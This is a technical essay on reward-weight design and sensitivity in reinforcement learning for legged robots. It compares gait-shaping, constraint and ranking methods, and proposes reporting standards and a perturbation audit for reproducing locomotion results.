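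With the baseline terms alone, the robot ran with its legs turned inward and often fell in turns. The inward legs probably made it more stable sideways early in training, and the posture persisted. Both kinds of posture term corrected this. The potential-based version learned only slightly faster and ended with a slightly higher baseline reward. Its variance across the ten runs was 0.946, against 1.905 for the ordinary version and 2.025 for the baseline. This is weak evidence of greater reliability, because with ten runs each, the variances would have to differ by a factor of about four to be statistically significant.

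Jeon and colleagues added one posture term at a time and varied its weight from 0.1 to 10 times the tuned value. The baseline reward changed far less with potential-based terms than with ordinary ones. With large weights on the ordinary terms, the robot held its posture but ran worse. The upright term hurt running the most, since a running body naturally leans and sways.

Part of this robustness comes from how they computed F. In the standard formula, a robot that holds a perfect posture gets a small penalty at every step, because γΦ − Φ is negative. They found that discounting inside F could make training unstable, so they set γ to 1 there, while PPO kept its usual 0.99. The sum then no longer cancels exactly, and becomes

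−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) [Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + …]

The second part is an ordinary posture reward at one hundredth of the weight. The potential-based upright term had a tuned weight of 1, so it affects the best gait about as much as an ordinary weight of 0.01. At the top of the sweep, the equivalent ordinary weight is 0.1, or 1% of the speed-tracking weight of 10. The ordinary upright term started at 5, so its sweep reached 50. A potential weight in the hundreds would probably start to change the best gait.

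The drawback of this insensitivity is that a designer can't use a potential to enforce a style. With a target height of 0.60 m, the robot ran with its body at 0.596 m on average under the ordinary reward and 0.639 m under the potential-based one. An energy penalty in potential form could no longer make a trot score better than a bound. The method therefore suits reward terms that help the robot learn, and the weights on speed, torque and smoothness need as much care as before. Jeon and colleagues also note that the control step implicitly scales the potential terms, because Φ changes less during a shorter step.

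### Writing the gait into the reward

A term that rewards the intended gait widens the range of weights over which that gait is best. In the two-gait example, gait B overtakes gait A at a penalty weight of 0.125. If gait A earns an extra 0.1 per step for its footfall pattern, this threshold triples to 0.15/0.40 = 0.375. A larger bonus raises the threshold further, but no finite bonus removes it.

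The clock-based reward of Siekmann and colleagues creates a margin like this. A cycle time runs from 0 to 1 in each stride, and a ratio sets the share of the stride each foot should spend swinging. The boundaries between swing and stance are gradual, so a foot that lands slightly early loses little reward. The policy receives clock signals as inputs because the same pose can earn different rewards at different points in the stride.

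One reward for several gaits gives the footfall terms a weight of 0.4, the command terms 0.3 and each of the three smoothness terms 0.1, and every term is bounded between 0 and 1. If the robot hops at 1 m/s when the clock specifies a walk with equal swing and stance times, one foot is always in the wrong phase, which lowers the reward by about 0.37 per timestep. The smoothness terms together can't change the reward by more than 0.3, so the robot can't make up for this loss by reducing torque or jerk. Doubling the smoothness weights would raise that limit to 0.6 and remove the guarantee.

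The guarantee also covers only the best policy, which may differ from the one that training finds. The multi-gait policies needed an extra penalty to learn to hop, and that penalty has its own weight of 0.1.

*Walk These Ways* (Margolis and Agrawal, 2022) makes the gait a command that an operator can set. Along with the speed command, the policy for the Unitree Go1 receives eight numbers: three timing offsets between the feet, the stepping frequency, the body's height and pitch, the stance width and the height of the foot swing. Training varies these numbers (the frequency, for example, between 1.5 and 4 Hz) and rewards the robot for matching them. Afterwards, an operator can change the gait by remote control without retraining the policy.

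They also combine the terms differently, multiplying the task reward by the exponential of the weighted penalties. The total therefore never becomes negative, even without clipping. If the penalties reduce the task reward by 10 per cent, doubling all their weights would reduce it by 19 per cent instead.

For comparison, Margolis and Agrawal trained a "gait-free" policy without the terms for matching the commanded gait. They tested both policies, with three seeds each, on platforms up to 16 cm high, which were not part of either policy's training. Across seeds, the gait-free policy's speed-tracking score had a standard deviation of 0.03, against 0.01 for each of four commanded gaits. For turning, the standard deviations were 0.06 and at most 0.01. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of spread, but the difference is consistent with the gait-free runs settling on different solutions. They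 did not test whether the gait terms also make the policy less sensitive to the other weights.

The benefits and drawbacks of commanding a gait depend on which gait is chosen. In simulation at 1 m/s, the commanded trot used 24 W, the gait-free policy 35 W and the commanded pronk 43 W. On the flat ground used for training, the gait-free policy tracked commands best, scoring 0.96 for speed and 0.92 for turning, compared with 0.95 and 0.89 for the trot and 0.91 and 0.81 for the pace. Its tracking advantage was largest when the robot had to run and turn fast at the same time.

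Results can also be sensitive to the gait's timing parameters. According to *Towards Dynamic Quadrupedal Gaits* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a fixed stride period and duty factor limit the speeds a robot can reach, while choosing them at random makes it harder for training to converge. For the Unitree Go2, they instead made both parameters fall exponentially with the commanded speed. The duty factor is about 0.40 at a Froude number of 0.25 and about 0.28 at a Froude number of 1. They took the general relationship from a model of a body on springs and calibrated it with training trials. One policy then learned to trot, bound, half-bound and gallop, but the two formulas contain six fitted constants.

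A reward machine specifies the order of the footfalls but leaves their timing looser. *Learning Quadruped Locomotion Policies Using Logical Rules* (DeFazio, Hayamizu and Zhang, 2024) describes each gait with a small set of states and rules for moving between them. The trot's two states record which diagonal pair of feet was last in the air. When the other pair lifts, the machine changes state, and the code multiplies the ordinary walking reward for that control step by 1,000. The policy receives the current state as an input, so it doesn't have to work out from past sensor readings which pair should lift next.

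The robot could collect this bonus more often by stepping faster, so a frequency command sets the minimum number of control steps between state changes, from 6 to 12. At 50 control steps a second, the shortest trot stride is then 0.24 to 0.48 s. Even at the slowest setting, about 99 per cent of the reward comes from the one step in 12 that changes the state. The penalties therefore have little influence over the order in which the feet move, but high torque or jerky motion between those steps also barely reduces the reward.

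They trained six gaits with five seeds each, and contact diagrams from simulation showed the intended order of footfalls for all six. They compared versions with and without the machine's state as an input, but they did not compare different sizes of bonus, which someone still has to choose. An earlier version by DeFazio and Zhang (2021), in *Leveraging Human Knowledge to Learn Quadruped Locomotion Policies*, set the bonus constant to 10,000 and multiplied it by a function of the distance moved.

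All of these designs fix the robot's gait before anyone knows whether it suits the task. In the experiments by DeFazio and colleagues, trotting used the least energy on flat ground, but on a steep climb it used 50 per cent more than pacing.

### Limits in place of penalty weights

A penalty weight is hard to choose because, unlike a limit, it has no direct physical meaning. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, kept three reward terms, for following commands, low torque and smooth actions, and expressed everything else as eleven limits. Some restrict how often something may happen, so that joint angles, for example, may leave their allowed range at most 2.5 per cent of the time. Others apply to averages in physical units, such as a foot clearance of at least 7 cm.

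The training algorithm maximises

J + Σ log(d_k − C_k) / t

where J is the return, C_k is the discounted total of the quantity that limit k restricts, d_k is the limit in the same units, and t is a constant. When C_k rises slightly, the objective falls at a rate of 1/(t(d_k − C_k)), which acts as a penalty weight that depends on the remaining margin. At t = 100, that weight is 0.1 with a margin of 0.1 and 10 with a margin of 0.001. A limit far from being reached thus has almost no effect, and one close to being broken dominates.

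An untrained robot breaks many limits at once, and the logarithm of a negative number is undefined. The algorithm therefore loosens each broken limit to slightly above the robot's current value and tightens it as the robot improves. A second constant, α, sets the size of that margin.

Kim and colleagues trained six quadrupeds and the humanoid Atlas this way, with masses from 11 to 135 kg. They changed only one of the three reward weights, the one on torque. They divided it by each robot's mass, but the remaining factor still ranged from 0.03 for the Mini Cheetah to 0.001 for Atlas. This fits the earlier calculation that squared torque grows much faster than mass.

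They also doubled the torque weight and then the smoothness weight on a quadruped called Raibo, and all eleven limits still held. One limit allows footfall timing to differ from the prescribed pattern by up to 0.25. The mismatch was 0.16 with the original weights, 0.15 after the first change and 0.14 after the second. The gait therefore stayed close to the prescribed trot, although doubling is a milder test than the hundredfold sweep by Jeon and colleagues. Changing the trot to a bound on the Mini Cheetah required only new timing offsets.

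The constants t and α are new sensitive numbers. Their effect on Raibo is visible in the average of unwanted body motion (bouncing, rolling and pitching), which had a limit of 0.35:

| t | α | Unwanted body motion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.45 |

Two of the five settings broke the limit. With t = 10, the robot stayed well inside every limit but probably earned less reward. Designers must also choose the limits. Kim and colleagues lowered the foot clearance to 5 cm for small robots, and they set the limit on unwanted body motion after looking at training logs. But a foot clearance in centimetres is easier to transfer to a robot of known size than a weight is, for the same reason that rewards in physical units are easier to transfer.

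*CaT* (2024), short for constraints as terminations, is simpler to add to PPO. When the robot violates a limit, the episode ends with some probability, so each violation risks losing future reward. The four-legged Solo-12 learned to cross challenging terrain with this method. The rule that sets the probability for each violation is itself a design choice, and *CaT* suggests looking for more principled versions.

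Limits can determine the gait, just as weights can. For example, Kordos and colleagues' limits on foot contact and air time kept their robot bounding.

### Putting speed before energy

When two goals conflict, a designer can rank them instead of weighting them. *Maximizing Quadruped Velocity by Minimizing Energy* (Mahankali, Lee and colleagues, 2024) does this with Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), which looks for the policy that uses the least energy among those with the best possible task reward. Multiplying the energy term by ten doesn't change which policy that is, so in theory the energy weight no longer matters.

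EIPO trains two policies at the same time. One maximises the task reward J alone. The other, which the robot will use, maximises αJ − F, where F is the energy used and α is a multiplier (unrelated to the α of Kim and colleagues). EIPO raises α if the second policy gets less task reward than the first, and lowers it if the second gets more. Liang and colleagues needed 176 training runs to find an energy weight for each speed, whereas EIPO adjusts α within one run, though it has to simulate both policies.

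Mahankali and colleagues trained a simulated Go1 to run as fast as possible, with three seeds per setting:

| Training method | Peak speed |
|---|---|
| EIPO | 2.86 m/s |
| PPO without an energy term | 2.12 m/s |
| PPO with a fixed energy weight, eight values from 0.0001 to 0.02 | 1.37 to 1.64 m/s |

The fixed weights span a factor of 200 but produce similar speeds, all well below the speed without an energy term. No weight within that range would have matched EIPO. EIPO also beat PPO without the energy term, even though PPO was then maximising only the task reward, so PPO must have stopped at a local optimum. Mahankali and colleagues suggest that the changing energy weight helped the search. If so, the gain came from better learning rather than from the ranking of the goals.

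A separate EIPO policy, trained to follow a range of speed commands, walked with long stance phases at low speed on the real robot and galloped at top speed, although no reward term specified a gait. The paper doesn't report whether all seeds led to the same gaits.

EIPO has its own settings. The energy weight started at 0.005 for walking on flat ground and at 0.0002 for rough ground and the speed test, and the multiplier's learning rate is 0.01. The paper doesn't report results for other values. Strict ranking can also be the wrong goal. In the two-gait example, it would choose gait A, which tracks slightly better, however much energy gait B saved.

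### Weights that follow the robot's tilt

Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, recompute the weights at every step from how close the robot is to its limits. Their method, ROGER (Reward-Oriented Gains via Embodied Regulation), takes each penalised quantity R_i and its limit τ_i and computes

Δ = min(Σ (R_i/τ_i)², 1)

Forward speed, the main reward, gets a weight of 1 − Δ, where Δ is the sum of the squared ratios of each estimate to its limit. The penalties share Δ in proportion to their squared ratios. With a limit of 0.2 rad on both roll and pitch, an estimated roll of 0.1 rad and pitch of 0.05 rad give Δ = 0.25 + 0.06 = 0.31, so speed keeps a weight of 0.69. If the estimated roll reaches 0.2 rad, speed gets no weight until the robot steadies itself. The estimates include a margin of three standard deviations to allow for exploration noise.

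The ROGER experiments used a simulated 60 kg Unitree B1, with at least ten runs per method. The learner was a small network built around a rhythm generator, rather than PPO. The rhythm generator makes stepping movements easy to find.

| Method | Final speed | Steps beyond the tilt limits |
|---|---|---|
| Speed reward only | about 0.6 m/s | most (tilts of over 30°) |
| Fixed penalty weight, chosen by grid search | about 0.3 m/s | 3 in 25,000 |
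| CRPO, which drops the speed reward when the robot breaks a limit | about 0.3 m/s | 0 in 25,000 |
| ROGER | 0.6 m/s | 1 in 50,000 |

The paper describes ROGER's speed as 50 per cent higher than that of the fixed penalty and CRPO, but the speeds were 0.6 and 0.3, so it was twice as high. The fixed penalty kept the robot almost entirely within the limits, so a well-chosen weight can achieve that. ROGER's advantage was that it reached the full speed without a search for penalty weights.

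A real B1 then learned to walk from scratch in five trials of almost an hour each, without falling. It reached 0.1 m/s after about ten minutes and 0.3 m/s after about forty. Its gait had short steps and little foot lift, which Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong attribute to the need to stay stable while exploring. Longer steps might be more efficient, but they are more likely to tilt the body beyond the limit. The tilt limit and the exploration noise therefore both influence the gait.

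Because the ratio is squared, the speed reward's weight is sensitive to the limit. With a roll of 0.1 rad and no pitch, the weight is 0.75 under a tilt limit of 0.2 rad and zero under a limit of 0.1 rad. A torque limit could cause more trouble, because a robot can't walk without torque, and if the limit is too low the speed reward never gets any weight. In a test on a simulated one-legged hopper trained with PPO, halving the torque and tilt limits made the hopper take longer to start earning the speed reward, but it still hopped forward.

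## What a table of weights tells someone reproducing or auditing a result

Papers on learned gaits usually include a table of reward weights. *Learning to Walk With Less* (2025), a study of quadrupeds in Isaac Lab, provides one "for completeness and reproducibility". Such a table shows which quantities the designer wanted to encourage or penalise, but it doesn't contain enough information to train the same gait, and it leaves out the search that produced the weights. According to *Constraints as Rewards* (2025), many successes with legged robots may have involved a lot of unreported trial and error with rewards.

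### What to report alongside the weights

| Item | What can differ without it |
|---|---|
| Code for each reward term, with its constants | Which gait the term favours |
| Whether the code multiplies rewards by the control step, and whether it clips negative totals | The size of every reward, by a factor of 50 at 50 Hz, and the cost of a very bad step |
| Physics step and control step | The balance between speed tracking and the penalties for falls, landings and jerky actions |
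| Discount factor, λ and steps between updates | How many seconds ahead a fall still affects learning |
| Algorithm, library version and settings | Which of several high-scoring gaits training finds |
| Robot model, including motor limits, controller stiffness and rotor inertia | The torque each gait needs |
| Simulator version and contact settings | How much the feet slide |
| Ranges of speed commands and randomised physics | The conditions the gait has to cope with |
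| Curriculum and any schedule for the weights | The rewards that apply while the gait is forming |
| Seeds, hardware and the gait from every run | Whether the published gait is typical |

An auditor who saw only a reward term's name and weight could be misled about its effect. LeggedGym-Ex's guide to writing rewards has an example called "gait symmetry", with a weight of −0.01, and an auditor would probably not guess that it discourages trotting. At each instant, the term penalizes differences in joint angles and velocities between the left and right front legs, and between the left and right hind legs. In a trot, the two front legs are half a stride apart, as are the two hind legs, so the robot incurs the penalty almost all the time. If the thigh and knee joints swing 0.3 rad either way at 2.5 strides a second, the penalty is about 0.18 per step, compared with a reward of 1.5 for perfect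 tracking under the guide's example weights. In a bound or a pronk, the left and right legs move together and the penalty is close to zero.

A short note can fill a gap in a table of weights. *Thor* (2025), a study of humanoids, notes under its reward table that it multiplies every weight by 0.02 s, so its penalty of −450 for failure subtracts 9 from the return. A footnote can also contain a detail that affects the control rate. Seo and colleagues mention in one that the original experiments with SimbaV2, a rival algorithm, repeated each action for two control steps on the same humanoid tasks, which halves the number of decisions per second. Seo and colleagues ran SimbaV2 without the repetition.

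The robot model also affects results. Isaac Gym, Nvidia's older simulator, sets rotor inertia (a motor's resistance to changes in its spinning speed) to zero by default. *SKooP* (2026), a study of legged robots, reports that zero rotor inertia causes failure in MuJoCo, and uses 0.005 kg·m² in its tests there. Contact settings can have visible effects even when the policy stays the same. In *A Framework for Deploying Learning-based Quadruped Loco-Manipulation* (2025), the robot's turning rate oscillated in Isaac Gym, while in MuJoCo, under the same policy, its feet slid as it stood still. Raising one MuJoCo friction setting from 1 to 100 made the tracking errors unrealistically low, according to the paper.

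*TAC-LOCO* (2026), which trains a quadruped to walk and handle objects, is a good example to follow for the rest of the list. It has separate tables for randomised physics, command ranges, observations, unweighted reward formulas and PPO settings. Its ground friction coefficient varies from 0.5 to 1.5, while *SKooP*'s varies from 1.0 to 3.0. At a coefficient of 1.0, a foot can push at up to 45 degrees from the vertical without slipping, but at 0.5 the limit is 27 degrees. With the same reward weights, a robot trained under *SKooP*'s range can take longer strides.

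A single column of weights may not describe the reward that the robot received, because the reward can change during training. In *Versatile Loco-Manipulation through Flexible Interlimb Coordination* (2025), the penalties start at zero and rise over the first 10,000 training steps. The humanoid method of Fu, He and colleagues edits its penalties between training phases, and did so at three of the eight phase boundaries in their two main runs.

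A curriculum can also depend on the reward function. In *Unified Locomotion Transformer with Simultaneous Sim-to-Real Transfer for Quadrupeds* (2025), a robot moves to harder terrain once it earns 80 per cent of the maximum tracking reward, and back to easier terrain below 25 per cent. Under the usual kernel, these thresholds correspond to steady speed errors of about 0.24 and 0.59 m/s. A kernel half as wide would halve both errors, so the robot would spend more of its training on easy ground.

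### Why the size of a weight doesn't show its influence

*Around the World* (2026) trains a 270 g quadruped with a squared-torque weight of −10. That is 50,000 times the −0.0002 that Sabatini and colleagues use for the Unitree quadrupeds, but the difference comes mostly from units and size. Multiplying the 16 kg Go2's torque weight by the 8/3 power of the mass ratio predicts about −10.7 for the smaller robot. The close match is partly luck, since the small robot's legs rotate continuously and its tracking weights are twice as large, but the two weights still penalize torque roughly equally once size is accounted for.

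Gagné-Labelle, Atanassov and Havoutis (2025), in *Acrobotics*, tested influence directly. They trained ANYmal on a simulated obstacle course, removed eleven reward terms one at a time, and retrained. These are four of the results:

| Version | Course completed | Average squared torque (N²m²) |
|---|---|---|
| All terms (90 per cent prediction interval) | 87 to 100% | 14,526 to 15,990 |
| No torque penalty | 1.2% | 31,588 |
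| No action-rate penalty | 0.2% | 16,136 |
| No joint-acceleration penalty | 92% | 16,677 |
| No torque-variation penalty | 89% | 14,996 |

Gagné-Labelle and colleagues suggest that the last two terms mattered little for completion because their weights are so small. The torque-variation weight is a million times smaller than the action-rate weight, and the joint-acceleration weight is 2.5 times the torque-variation weight. This can't be the full explanation, because a penalty also depends on the size of the quantity being weighted. Both ratios match the parkour rewards in *Pretraining-finetuning Framework for Efficient Co-design* (2024), where the torque weight is −0.00001, 10,000 times smaller than the action-rate weight. If *Acrobotics* uses the same values, a tiny weight was essential. Even at that torque weight, a squared torque of 15,000 produces a penalty of 0.15 per step, and the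 joint-acceleration penalty would be equally large if each joint accelerated at about 220 rad/s².

The interval comes from only four baseline policies, so it extends about 2.6 standard deviations either side of the mean, and substantial effects could fall inside it. With eleven terms and three measures, about three results would also fall outside a 90 per cent interval by chance. The collapses are far too large for either problem to explain.

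An easier first step is to log how much each term contributes per second, as legged_gym-style code and mjlab do. In the best run of Khandelwal and Gupta, speed tracking contributed about 6 and turning 2.7. The largest contribution from a penalty was about −0.4, for contact forces, with a weight of −0.01. The height and tilt penalties had weights a thousand times larger, −10 each, but contributed almost nothing.

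If a term contributes almost nothing to the total reward, it may be irrelevant, or the robot may have learned to avoid whatever it penalises. To find out which, an auditor needs the term's unweighted value in a policy trained with that weight at zero. For example, if the term penalises tilt and the robot tilts much more without it, the penalty has a strong influence despite its tiny contribution. If the robot tilts just as little, the penalty has no influence on tilt. Comparing the two policies also shows whether the gait changes.

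LeggedGym-Ex deletes reward terms with zero weight before training, and mjlab's reward code skips them, according to neverorfrog's *task layer*, so their values never reach the log. Setting the weight to a millionth of its usual value keeps the term in the log, and dividing the logged value by that weight recovers the raw quantity. LeggedGym-Ex suggests a debugging routine that prints every term by calling its function again. The air-time function adds 0.02 s to the timer of each airborne foot whenever it runs, so printing the rewards slightly changes them.

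### Checking the gait itself

The episode return can't confirm that a reproduction has the same gait, because two gaits can earn nearly equal returns. Seo and colleagues also suggest that return may not capture whether a policy is useful. *UniLab* (2026) describes a training system that uses different reward shaping for each of its two physics engines, and warns that returns from policies trained on different engines aren't comparable.

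Khandelwal and Gupta saw total reward rise while speed tracking got worse, and they recommend dividing each term's logged value by its weight. Total reward was about 116 with speed and turning weights of 5 and 2.5, and about 155 with weights of 7 and 3.5, but the normalised tracking value was about 0.88 both times. Dividing by the weight makes a single term comparable between runs, but it doesn't show how the feet move.

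Speed error alone also doesn't show the full effect of a change in rewards. *PGTT* (2025) trains a quadruped to climb stairs with a reward for moving each foot on schedule. Removing that reward lowered the success rate on 7 cm steps from 83.4 to 75.5 per cent, while speed tracking hardly changed. In *Gait in Eight* (2025), where a real quadruped learns to walk without simulation, extra penalties halved the number of falls during training at the same target speed.

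A better check measures phase offsets, duty factor and stride period for every seed, at several fixed speed commands with exploration noise switched off. Foot clearance, cost of transport, speed error and fall rate describe how well the robot executes the gait. Phase offsets wrap around, so 0.98 and 0.02 of a stride are nearly the same moment, but their ordinary average is 0.5. Averaging two trotting seeds this way could make diagonal feet that land almost together appear to land half a stride apart. Converting each offset to an angle, averaging the sines and cosines, and converting back gives the correct average, 0.

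### A perturbation audit

Suppose an auditor with working code and a 12-term reward wants to know whether the published gait depends on precise weights. The auditor raises and lowers each weight by 20 per cent, one at a time, and trains five seeds per setting. With five more runs at the published weights, that makes 12 × 2 × 5 + 5 = 125 runs. At an assumed 20 minutes each, they take about 42 hours on one graphics card, or a little over ten on four.

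The time the audit takes depends mostly on the task. *Acrobotics* needed about four hours per policy, so the audit's 125 runs would take 500 hours, or three weeks on one card. *Learning Natural and Robust Hexapod Locomotion over Complex Terrains via Motion Priors* (2025) needed about 35 hours per run for its six-legged robot, so 125 runs would take six months.

Even a 20 per cent change in a weight can matter. Khandelwal and Gupta's policy collapsed when the height and tilt penalties changed by that much, from −10 to −12. The tracking weight deserves particular attention, because raising it by 20 per cent has the same effect on the best gait as lowering the other eleven weights by 17 per cent.

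Five seeds per setting can detect only drastic changes. If all five baseline runs trot, at least four of the five runs at a changed weight have to use another gait before Fisher's exact test, which compares two sets of counts, gives p below 0.05. Fifteen more baseline runs would add five hours and improve all 24 comparisons. If all 20 baseline runs trot, two of five runs using another gait at a changed weight give p = 0.03. Four of five give p = 0.0004, which stays significant after a correction for 24 comparisons.

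The audit would still miss several things:

- **Interactions between terms.** Fu, He and colleagues found that their AI-generated appearance score raised joint acceleration by 136 per cent when it was the only addition to the reward. Removing it from the full reward had no measurable effect.
- **Distant switches.** Kordos and colleagues' Go2 probably switched from a bound to a trot at about a fortieth of the final energy weight, so changing that weight by 20 per cent would reveal nothing. Removing each of the 12 terms in turn, with five seeds, would catch such a switch, at a cost of 60 more runs and 20 hours.
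- **Constants inside the terms**, such as kernel widths, air-time thresholds and target heights, and everything else in the reporting list.

Changing all the weights at once would use the runs more efficiently. A standard design of 16 combinations sets each of the 12 weights high in eight combinations and low in the other eight. With five seeds per combination, the audit needs 80 runs, and the effect of each weight is estimated by comparing 40 runs with the other 40, instead of five with five. However, this design can't separate the effect of one weight from the joint effects of certain pairs, so it works best as a first screen, followed by separate tests of the weights that seem to matter.

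### How researchers report results now

Locomotion papers often use three seeds. Seo and colleagues used three for FastTD3 but only one for their SimbaV2 baseline. But Kordos and colleagues trained twelve seeds per variant, and *The Open Ant* (2026), which describes a physical four-legged research robot, used 30 seeds in simulation to test a single setting, the reward scale for SAC. A larger scale made learning faster.

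In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained eight algorithms with 20 seeds on eight simulated tasks, several of them with walking bodies. On average, the 95 per cent confidence interval extended about 90 per cent of the mean to either side with two seeds, 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five. With ten, it extended about 5 per cent on the easiest tasks and 30 per cent on the hardest. On two tasks the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to give similar results. If these are ordinary t-intervals, the figures for three and five seeds imply a standard deviation between seeds of about 17 per cent of the mean. Detecting a 10 per cent difference between two methods would then take about 46 runs of each, by the usual rule for 80 per cent power.

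Comparisons without confidence intervals are even riskier. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises work by Agarwal and colleagues (2021) on a benchmark of Atari games, where comparing single average scores from five runs per game produced false positives more than half the time. Several well-known improvements vanished or reversed once the analysis included uncertainty. The exact false-positive rate may not apply to robot gaits.

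NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, encourages authors to release code but does not require it. Its checklist asks for the exact command and environment needed to reproduce the results, but reviewers are told not to reject a paper simply for lacking code unless code is central to the contribution. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) reproduces this text and answers "No" to the question about open access.

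The two recent attempts that come closest to independently reproducing a locomotion result each moved a published method to another robot, and both failed. Gagné-Labelle and colleagues trained the first stage of Extreme Parkour, a method designed for the small A1, on the much heavier ANYmal. The robot completed none of 30 attempts at their course. They saw the policy's action noise grow during training until the actions were almost random, and they suspect ANYmal's slower joints contributed. Khandelwal and Gupta's AI agent ported HIMLoco, another published quadruped method, to the DHAV1. The robot usually survived its episodes by standing still, and its speed error was above 1.4 m/s. With the same reward, PPO got the error below 0.3 m/s.

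Neither attempt shows that the original result was wrong. Khandelwal and Gupta say that their evidence concerns one port in one project, and an error in the port could produce the same failure. A real test would be to run the original training code on the original robot model with new seeds, then compare the footfalls.

### Are complete configuration files enough?

An engineer could object that most of the reporting list is unnecessary if the researchers release their full configuration in a container, a package that holds the exact version of every program. The container would include the timestep, discount factor, robot model and term code, so nobody would have to copy numbers from a PDF. Zakka, Liao and colleagues designed mjlab to install with a single command and included reference tasks. According to Isaac Lab's *Reproducibility and Determinism*, a scene made of rigid bodies and joints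 gives identical results on the same hardware and simulator version.

This argument is largely right for repeating a run on the same robot and simulator, provided that the files record the settings the run used. In LeggedGym-Ex, a robot's settings extend a set of defaults. If its block of weights inherits from the default block, any default weight it doesn't list still applies. Otherwise, as in one of the guide's examples, only the listed weights apply. *RoboSeed* (2026), a release protocol for robot manipulation models, asks for snapshots of the "effective" configuration, along with code commits, dependencies, seeds and the statistics that normalise the policy's inputs.

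Rounding can still make an exact copy behave differently on other hardware, which is also why Isaac Lab advises randomising friction only at the start of a run. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports that runs of a simulated racing task with identical configurations can diverge substantially, and recommends reproducing averages over seeds, with their intervals, rather than a single run.

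Repeating a run exactly doesn't show that its result holds for other seeds. *GzDRL* (2026) used PPO to train a simulated robot to hover. The learning curves from five runs with the same seed coincided, while those from five different seeds were widely spread. A container with a fixed seed can therefore keep reproducing a lucky run. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a more useful standard, which requires a traceable experiment, measured variance, and conclusions that don't depend on one hidden seed.

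Configuration files help least when the robot or simulator changes. The settings sometimes still work, as when *PGTT* produced walking on ANYmal C with unchanged hyperparameters in a preliminary test. But the files don't show which values are specific to the original robot. The rotor inertia of zero in *SKooP* and the 1.1 m height threshold that Fu, He and colleagues copied to a shorter humanoid were both in the configuration, and both caused failures when the robot or simulator changed.

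The audit supplies some of this missing information. If a robot of unchanged shape carries 10 per cent more mass, its joint torques in the same posture rise by 10 per cent and their squares by 21 per cent. This increases the torque penalty about as much as raising its reward weight by 20 per cent, so the audit's run with a higher torque weight gives a rough idea of how the gait responds to a modest payload. A move from a Go2 to an ANYmal is far outside the range the audit covers.
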